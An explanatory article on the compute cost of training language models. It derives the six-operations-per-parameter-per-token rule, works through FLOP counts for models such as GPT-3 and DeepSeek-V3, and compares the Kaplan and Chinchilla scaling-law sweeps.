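# What drives the compute cost of training a language model: dataset size, parameter count and tokens processed

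## The question and the quantities in it

Training a language model, a program that predicts text, means adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions are good. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, which accounts for most of the cost. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020), a short guide for engineers and outsiders on natural language processing (NLP), names three cost drivers: the size of the dataset, the size of the model, and the training volume, meaning the total amount of text the model processes. The researchers, from the language-model company AI21 Labs, wrote that they were "not aware of a formula that tells you how many FLOPs" a given performance needs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

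The gap matters because anyone planning a large run has to choose the model size and the amount of text before seeing a result, and few can afford a second run. Researchers have since found formulas for parts of the problem. Each formula holds for the kind of model and text it was based on, and it is still unclear how far the formulas can be combined.

Sharir and colleagues estimated the list price of one training run on rented cloud machines for three sizes of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All three models were trained on the same 15 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books. The last column below shows price divided by size.

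| Parameters | Price of one run | Price per million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $23 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $29 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $53 |

The largest model has 13.6 times the parameters of the smallest and costs 32 times as much to train. If cost had grown only in proportion to parameter count, the largest run would have cost about $34,000. Dataset size can't explain the difference, because both runs used the same dataset. The most likely explanation is that the larger models went through the text more times. If cost is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens processed (a token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of a word), the largest run processed about 2.3 times as many tokens as the smallest. This is a guess, because Sharir and colleagues give no token counts for the three runs. Large models can also cost more per operation,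 since they run on many chips at once and the chips lose time exchanging data.

The prices are also only ballpark figures from AI21's internal data, and a buyer with a discount or its own machines would pay less. For an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, another Google model, Sharir and colleagues estimated from what Google had released that one run cost well above $1.3 million. The price of an operation also changes over time. They cite a Google report that better hardware and software cut the cost of training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, by 38 percent. Shoham said the same task could cost $100,000 or $1 million, depending on how patient the researcher is and what the organisation will pay, in remarks that appear in VentureBeat's *AI model training costs on the rise highlighting need for new solutions*. The number of operations in a single run is the same whoever pays, so researchers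 mostly count FLOPs and convert to money at the end.

The three drivers alone don't determine even the number of FLOPs. BERT-style training takes fewer FLOPs than training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at comparable model size, data size and number of steps. A method called ELECTRA runs a second model, the "generator", alongside the one in training, which increases the compute per step, but it needs fewer steps and uses less compute overall. The recipe is everything about a run apart from its size: the architecture, the mix of text, the software that splits text into tokens, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, and the settings of all these.

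### Parameters, tokens and operations

Before training, the parameters hold random values. Pretraining, the first stage of training, runs the model through a large collection of text, the corpus. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. BERT is a partial exception because it fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers to tasks and requires additional operations.

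The amount of text can mean two quantities. Dataset size, written U, is the number of tokens in the corpus, counting each once. Tokens processed, written D, is the number of tokens the model goes through during training, including repeats. If a lab trains a model on a corpus of 1 billion tokens for four epochs, or full passes, U is 1 billion and D is 4 billion. If a second lab trains the same model with the same recipe for one epoch on a corpus of 4 billion tokens, U and D are both 4 billion. The two runs take the same amount of arithmetic and cost the same, because processing a token takes as much arithmetic the fourth time as the first. The resulting models may still differ in quality, because three quarters of the tokens processed in the first run were repeats.

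A larger dataset raises the compute cost of training only if the lab uses it to process more tokens. U and D are equal when a lab trains on its corpus just once, but D exceeds U when text runs short and the lab repeats it. Sharir and colleagues listed the limited supply of useful text among the factors that might hold costs down. That supply limits U, but whether it also limits spending depends on how much a model gains from training on the same text again, which can only be determined by experiment.

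### Loss and perplexity

Performance needs a definition as well, and the handiest one comes out of pretraining itself. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, starts from surprisal. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its surprisal at that token is −log₂ p, in bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. Loss, or in full cross-entropy loss, is the average surprisal over a text:

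loss = (1/T) × the sum of −log₂ p over all T tokens

Suppose a model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the loss, which is their average, is 2 bits per token. Perplexity reverses the logarithm, giving 2², or 4. This equals the perplexity of a uniform guess among four tokens. Most papers use natural logarithms, which change the loss to 1.39 but leave the perplexity at 4. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

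A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. Greene's bits are literally bits of storage, and the total surprisal is the smallest number of them that will store the text for a reader who has the same model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, uses this equivalence to describe pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, from a very large corpus. He also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's source code. For GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, the table in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7 if the logarithms are natural. Source code is repetitive, so this figure probably wouldn't hold for novels.

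A model that has read a text several times may have partly memorised it, so researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model needs 500 bits for a 1,000-byte passage. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200, the loss is 2 bits per token with the first and 2.5 with the second, though the model predicts equally well in both cases. The loss per byte is 0.5 bits either way, so bits per byte is the safer unit for comparing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on the concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

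Loss can't fall to zero, because most sentences could go on in several ways and no predictor will always know which. Formulas for loss therefore include a constant, the loss floor E, whose true value nobody knows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself concedes.

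### From compute to loss, and from loss to tasks

People who pay for a model usually want it to do tasks such as answering medical questions or fixing software, rather than to reach a low loss for its own sake. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. Sharir and colleagues knew of a paper from the same year, by Jared Kaplan and others, on how model size and compute affect perplexity. They thought its method might offer hints but did not think it answered their question.

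That leaves two links to find. One runs from training compute, written C (the total FLOPs spent in training), to loss. The other runs from loss to success at tasks. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing web text for training, has a formula for each, which its researchers use to compare datasets without training a full-size model on every one:

loss = E + A / C^α

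accuracy = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(k(loss − L₀)))

In the loss formula, A and α are constants fitted to a series of small training runs of increasing size. In the accuracy formula, b is the score from guessing, 0.25 for questions with four options, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and k is the curve's steepness. A model whose loss equals L₀ would get 62.5 percent on that test. Inverting the two formulas converts a target accuracy into a target loss, and then into a number of FLOPs, which is what Sharir and colleagues were missing.

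The compute a scaling law predicts depends heavily on its constants, which are fitted to many training runs. Halving the distance between the loss and its floor takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, where α is one of these constants. *Blu-WERP* allows α to range from 0.05 to 0.60. Halving the distance takes about three times the compute at 0.60 and about a million times at 0.05. *Blu-WERP* also fits the constants separately for each dataset. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling laws, finds that studies reach different conclusions on basic points, such as how many tokens to process per parameter. The choice of equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law.

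The clearest evidence of how compute affects loss comes from controlled sweeps, in which researchers vary model size and token count and keep the rest of the training recipe fixed. Other experiments limit the amount of text available, or keep compute fixed and change the recipe. The strictest test is a forecast, in which researchers fit the scaling law to small runs, predict the loss of a large one, then train it and compare. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, identifies the dependable relationship as the one between parameters, the amount of data from a fixed distribution, and held-out loss.

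Trends over time are weaker evidence. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation group METR, fit Pachocki's figures for 13 models against release dates. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the fit is against release dates, the faster decline could come from more compute, a better recipe or a larger share of code in the training text.

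Researchers study the link from loss to task performance by comparing benchmark scores with held-out loss across many models. Within a single study the fit can be very tight. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained repeatedly on the same text and others on paraphrases. On every benchmark, all the models fall on one curve of score against held-out loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) covers both links, from compute to loss and from loss to task performance, for models of particle-physics data. It measures performance by background rejection, the ability to discard events that merely resemble the ones a physicist is looking for. Across 141 pretrained models per task, lower loss went with better rejection, so a physicist can estimate in advance the compute needed to reach a target. The result covers one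 family of models within one range of compute, and none of them is a language model.

The link is weaker between model families. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), pretrained models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than models trained with less. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, from its perplexity after pretraining and its release date. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Ivanov also uses an extreme example to show that the link need not hold. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability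 to something that does occur, but it could be highly capable otherwise.

Much of the drift comes from training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

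Benchmark accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a model can improve for a long time before its score moves. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a dispute over whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from the scoring. Some researchers fit accuracy directly to compute, without using loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions a two-constant law of this kind that works within a single training recipe once the model does better than guessing.

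Researchers can take some compute figures from published records of real training runs, though size, recipe and date usually change together from one run to the next. When a developer reports only the number of parameters and tokens, researchers usually estimate compute as six operations per parameter per token processed, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed.

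## Counting the operations: parameters times tokens

The estimate C ≈ 6ND comes from counting the operations a chip performs with each parameter for each token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying that list by matrices, which are tables of parameters, so one small matrix is enough to show where the six comes from.

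### Six operations per parameter

Take a matrix with two rows, (1, 2, 1) and (3, −1, 2). It has six parameters. A token arrives as the list (2, 1, 3), and the chip multiplies each parameter in a row by the matching number in the list and adds up the products:

1×2 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 7

3×2 − 1×1 + 2×3 = 11

If the running total starts at zero, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes 12 operations, two per parameter.

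Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It starts at the model's output and moves back one layer at a time. Suppose the calculations for the later layers have shown that the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the 7 and falls by 1 for each unit added to the 11. To find each parameter's effect on the loss, the chip multiplies the figure for that parameter's row (0.5 or −1) by the input that the parameter multiplied. For the top-left parameter, that is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The chip then adds each of the six products to a total for that parameter over all the tokens in the batch, so this step takes six multiplications and six additions, or 12 operations.

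The chip must also compute the effect of each of the three inputs, because the backward pass uses those figures in the layer before. For the first input, the effect is 0.5×1 + (−1)×3 = −2.5. This step again uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which adds 12 operations. The backward pass therefore takes 24 operations, twice as many as the forward pass, and the two passes together take 36 operations for six parameters.

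The size of the matrix makes no difference to the ratio. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online book on training large models, derives it for a matrix of any shape. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide from an open-source research group, splits the total for a whole run in the same way:

forward pass ≈ 2ND

backward pass ≈ 4ND

C ≈ 6ND

The optimizer adds almost nothing to the operation count. It updates each parameter once per batch, which takes perhaps a dozen operations, and a batch contains many tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives a batch size of 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model.

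Published counts can differ by a factor of two because many chips do a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, which can be counted as one operation or two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, counts it as two because chip makers usually do so when they advertise a chip's speed. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, counts it as one, so his formulas give about 3ND where most others give 6ND.

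### Attention and the length of the context

A transformer layer also does some arithmetic that doesn't use parameters directly. In attention, the model compares each token with the others in its context, the text it processes at once, and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Both steps multiply intermediate results by each other, so a count based on parameters leaves them out.

Let s be the number of tokens in the context, l the number of layers and w the width, meaning the length of the list that represents a token. Comparing one token with s others takes about 2sw operations per layer, and mixing in the results takes another 2sw. The backward pass triples this to 12sw. A standard layer has about 12w² parameters, so N ≈ 12lw², and the compute becomes

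C ≈ 6ND × (1 + s/(6w))

The correction for attention depends only on the ratio of context length to width. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds at most 2.8 percent. Brown and colleagues left it out of their estimates because it typically uses less than 10 percent of the total compute.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) also dropped the attention term in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They put it at s/(12w), half as large, because they counted the comparison step but not the mixing step. *How To Scale Your Model* gives s/(8w), which assumes a newer kind of layer with 16w² parameters. These differences hardly matter at GPT-3's context length, but they start to matter with long contexts. By the s/(8w) version, a model of width 8,192 uses as much compute on attention as on everything else once the context reaches about 64,000 tokens.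 At 128,000 tokens, the total would be three times 6ND.

The 2023 paper *nanoLM* (2023), which predicts the loss of large models from small ones, has a fuller formula for the operations in one batch of B sequences, each s tokens long:

96 × B × s × l × w² × (1 + s/(6w) + V/(16lw))

The middle term in the brackets is the attention correction again. V is the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens the model can read or write. Its term covers the last step, where the model scores every possible next token. For GPT-3, with a vocabulary of about 50,000, that term is 0.3 percent.

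Since N ≈ 12lw², the 96 amounts to eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The extra two are consistent with a run that does the forward pass twice. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing them takes about 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a 64-layer model of width 8,192. To save memory, labs discard some of these results and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them raises the number of operations by a third without changing the trained model, and most published estimates of C leave out this extra work.

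With all these terms included, the total number of operations is still proportional to D, the number of tokens. Context length changes the number of operations per token.

### Parameters that do little or no work on a token

The six operations apply only to parameters that take part in processing a given token. In three common cases some do not.

The embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. It has one row per vocabulary entry, and the chip only looks up the row it needs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of formulas for counting operations, lists this lookup as zero operations. In the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 125 million parameters and a width of 768, the table holds about 39 million parameters, or 31 percent of the total. In the full GPT-3, it holds 0.4 percent.

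The output step multiplies the token's final list of numbers by a table of the same shape and uses every row. GPT-style models use one table for both the input and output steps, so all its parameters are used at the output, and 6ND with all parameters included is about right. If a model has two separate tables, only the output table should count toward N. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines N this way, leaving out the input embedding and keeping the output layer.

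Other studies count parameters differently. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan's group excluded embeddings from both parameters and compute, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included everything. The choice makes a negligible difference for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but scaling studies rely on many small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites the finding that ignoring embeddings biases estimates for small models and is a main reason studies have reached different exponents.

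Mixture-of-experts models need a much larger correction. In these models a layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The rest do nothing for that token, in either the forward or the backward pass. The right number for the formula is therefore the active parameters, those that any one token uses:

C ≈ 6 × N(active) × D

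*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) plots operations per token against total parameters, N. Models without experts lie close to the expected line of 2N per forward pass, while mixture-of-experts models fall far below it because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The data-preparation company DatologyAI therefore counts only active parameters in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). It gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs for training Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, on 17 trillion tokens. Using total parameters would have given a figure about 31 times as high.

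An encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5, also uses only some of its parameters on each token, though the reduction is smaller. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the input text, and the other half, the decoder, writes the output. Each token goes through only one of them, so half of the parameters act on it and the cost is about 3ND.

### Three worked counts

T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 1 trillion tokens. With half the parameters acting on each token, Brown and colleagues get

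11 × 10^9 × 1 × 10^12 × 3 = 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs

For GPT-3 they use the unrounded size, 174.6 billion parameters, and 300 billion tokens:

174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 × 6 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs

GPT-3 has 16 times the parameters of T5-11B but took only 9.5 times the compute to train, because OpenAI trained it on fewer than a third as many tokens. The compute ratio would have been even lower if GPT-3, like T5-11B, used only some of its parameters on each token, but it uses all of them.

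The operation count for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, depends heavily on whether N is the total or the active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

| N used for DeepSeek-V3 | Operations per token | Compute for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 671 billion | 4.0 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
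| Active, 37 billion | 2.2 × 10^11 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The two results differ by a factor of 18, and DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining show that the lower one is right. The lower count means each chip, an Nvidia H800, averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is plausible during training. The higher count would require 6.2 × 10^15 per second, about three times the chip's peak rate even with 8-bit numbers.

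*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports about 250 billion training operations per token for a context of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from 6 × 37 billion. That makes 3.7 × 10^24 operations for the run, 13 percent more than the simple formula gives. Attention probably accounts for most of the gap, since the standard correction for it at that context length and a width of 7,168 is about 10 percent. A module that predicts an additional token also adds some work, and its 14 billion parameters are not included in the 671 billion. The published figures are not precise to the last few percent, though. The same table lists 394 billion operations per token for a 72-billion-parameter model without experts, while 6N gives 432 billion.

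Press also checked his formulas against DeepSeek-V3 and got 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which he took as good agreement with the GPU-hours the company reported. The match is partly luck, because two of his choices roughly cancel. He counts a multiply-add as one operation, which halves the count for the parameters to about 1.7 × 10^24. But he also assumes a training context of 32,000 tokens, eight times the length in DeepSeek's own count, which adds about 1.3 × 10^24 for attention. His total is therefore not comparable with figures that follow the usual convention.

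An error of 10 or 15 percent is tolerable in these estimates. A mistake about which parameters are active, or about how multiply-adds are counted, causes a much larger error that isn't visible in the formula.

### How the two factors compound

Because C is a product, doubling either N or D doubles the compute, and doubling both quadruples it. A small model can take as much compute to train as a large one if it processes enough text. RoBERTa-Large, a BERT-style model with 355 million parameters, processed 2 trillion tokens, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model processed 300 billion. Brown and colleagues estimate that each took about 50 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

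OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so only N, the parameter count, varies. From the smallest model to the largest, both parameters and compute rise by a factor of about 1,400. Brown et al. estimate that BERT-Base and BERT-Large each trained on 250 billion tokens, so the larger model took 3.3 times as many operations. Sharir et al. at AI21 give list prices for models of those two sizes that differ by a factor of four. If AI21's runs also used equal token counts, the larger run cost about a fifth more per operation.

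Labs usually don't hold D fixed as they build larger models. The Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a given amount of compute, for reasons that come from its sweeps of model size and text. With D = 20N, the formula becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
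| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Under this rule, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as many operations to train. Press applies the rule to a 6.7-billion-parameter academic model and a 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 26 times the parameters and needs about 740 times the operations, slightly more than 26 squared because he also gives it a longer context.

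Compute grows as the square of the parameter count only if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, and in real models it varies widely. GPT-3 processed 1.7 tokens per parameter, well below the recommended 20, and T5-11B processed 91. At GPT-3's size, 20 tokens per parameter would have meant 3.5 trillion tokens and almost 12 times the compute. For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't obvious which parameter count the ratio should use. DeepSeek-V3 processed 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the recommended figure, but 400 per active parameter. If the ratio uses total parameters, compute is 6 × N(active) × 20 × N(total). This still grows as the square if a lab scales both counts together, but only in proportion to the total if the lab adds experts and keeps the active count constant.

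### Where dataset size comes in

Dataset size, U, enters this count only through D, the number of tokens processed, but the literature often blurs the two. EleutherAI defines the D in its formula as the dataset size, which is correct for a run that reads its corpus exactly once. Kaplan and colleagues reserved D for the dataset and wrote compute as 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of training steps, so that BS is the number of tokens processed. Their standard run took 250,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens, on a dataset of 22.9 billion, so the model went through the text nearly six times.

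GPT-3 goes the other way. Its training mix drew on five collections with 499 billion tokens between them, but OpenAI stopped at 300 billion. The lab also sampled what it regarded as better text more often:

| Collection | Size in tokens | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
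| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

Training used less than half of the web text but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Based on the size of each source and the number of passes over it, about 240 billion of the 300 billion training tokens were distinct. Using the full dataset's 499 billion tokens in the formula would overestimate the compute by two thirds.

### What the count leaves out

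C measures arithmetic that contributes to the model, but a lab pays for chips by the hour, and chips spend much of each hour waiting for data from memory or from one another. EleutherAI warns that the speeds in hardware specifications are never reached in practice. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a set of worked problems, estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. On 8,960 of Google's TPU chips, each able to do 4.59 × 10^14 operations a second, that would take 18 days at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed it would take 44 days, and the solution leaves open whether a real run could reach that speed.

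The waiting is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes such training as limited by communication unless engineers design around it. An 18-fold saving in operations can therefore reduce the cost of training by less than 18-fold.

Chip time also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The count weights 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although 8-bit numbers need half the memory and a modern chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so two runs with equal C can differ noticeably in chip time because of precision alone. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic.

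Failed runs also use operations that 6ND does not include. If training goes wrong and engineers return to an earlier saved copy of the model, the chips process the tokens since that copy again, but D as usually reported doesn't grow. DeepSeek stated that V3 needed no such rollbacks. Its published cost still excluded earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data, so 3.3 × 10^24 operations describes the final pretraining run and is a poor estimate of the whole project's total.

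DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens also exclude the text used after pretraining, when the model was fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text, and each generated token requires a forward pass before training on it begins.

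## Sweeps of model size and tokens: how the loss responds

Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes as many FLOPs as training a model of 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. Researchers can't tell from the FLOP count which model will have the lower loss, so they train both and compare.

In a sweep, researchers train models across a grid of sizes and token counts, then fit a formula with a few constants to the final losses. If the formula fits well, they can use it to estimate the loss for combinations that nobody has trained, though the estimates are less reliable for combinations larger than any in the grid.

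### Two sweeps with conflicting advice

In a 2020 sweep at OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. At a fixed parameter count N, the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of depths and widths, so scaling laws can represent model size by N alone. When text was plentiful, each doubling of N cut the loss by about 5%.

To work out how to split a compute budget, they fitted the loss to the number of parameters and the number of training steps, S. The formula was

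loss = (N₀/N)^0.077 + (S₀/S)^0.76

where N₀ and S₀ are fitted constants. The second term shrinks quickly as training gets longer, while the first shrinks very slowly as the model grows. Past a fairly short run, then, extra compute does more good as extra parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. A lab with 100 times the compute should make its model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as many tokens.

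Labs built GPT-3 and other models in line with this advice. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters and processed 270 billion tokens.

In a larger sweep, the Chinchilla study, DeepMind trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). Each run used less than one epoch of the corpus, so no text was repeated.

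They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained each model size for four different lengths and checked, at every level of compute, which size had the lowest loss. They also fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and varied the model size within each, so that larger models got fewer tokens. When they plotted loss against size for one budget, the points formed a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point were too small to make good use of so much text, and models to the right had too few tokens to learn from. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

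loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The additive law gives the loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss floor, A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

With these methods, the best parameter count N grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, all well below Kaplan's C^0.73. A lab with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget version on a second web corpus and on computer code, and the best model size and token count again grew at about the same rate.

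### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind calculated that training Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for that amount of compute had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model and named it Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens processed | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
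| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on most of the tasks where DeepMind had scores for both.

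The two runs differ in more than their split of compute. Chinchilla used a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text, and a newer optimizer that lowered the loss in the team's own tests. It also processed over four times as much text, which raises the chance that some test passages were in its training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench. The compute budgets match only roughly, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher by the 6ND formula. The result still strongly favours the smaller model, but it comes from a single pair of large runs, and nobody trained models of intermediate size at that budget.

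### Why the two sweeps disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and most recipes lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. Two later studies tested this idea, and both found that it explains very little of the difference.

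*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reports more than 900 runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The team first reproduced Kaplan's setup and then changed it one step at a time. The table gives the results for one of its two web corpora. The middle column shows the exponent of C in the growth of the best model size, which is 0.50 when parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

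| Setup | Growth of best N with C | Best tokens per parameter over the range |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's operations | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run's own length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

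Kaplan's group left the output layer and the embeddings out of its counts of parameters and compute. The output layer accounts for about a tenth of the compute in a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, but most of it in the smallest models. Leaving it out made small models seem smaller and less compute-intensive than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

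The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. At small compute budgets, that was at least as long as the entire best run. Small models needed extra tokens just to finish the warm-up, so the best token count was too high at small budgets and rose little as budgets grew.

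The large fixed batch caused a similar problem, because a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches allowed more updates. These corrections lowered the loss substantially for small models but only slightly for large ones. If a team tunes its recipe for large models and uses it unchanged on small ones, the sweep will overstate the benefit of increasing model size.

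Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length, which was Hoffmann's explanation, moved the figure only from 0.60 to 0.57, so it doesn't change the best split much. It is still worth doing because it reduced the loss substantially, even at the larger scales.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. The researchers assumed the additive law was correct and calculated what Kaplan's group would have measured by leaving out embeddings on models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.6 billion. The embedding table makes up half of a model with around 20 million total parameters, and more than half of smaller models. In the simulated sweep, the optimal model size grew with compute as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on the constants used, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. The researchers also trained five tiny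 models, and the same runs gave C^0.49 when they counted all parameters and C^0.74 when they left out embeddings.

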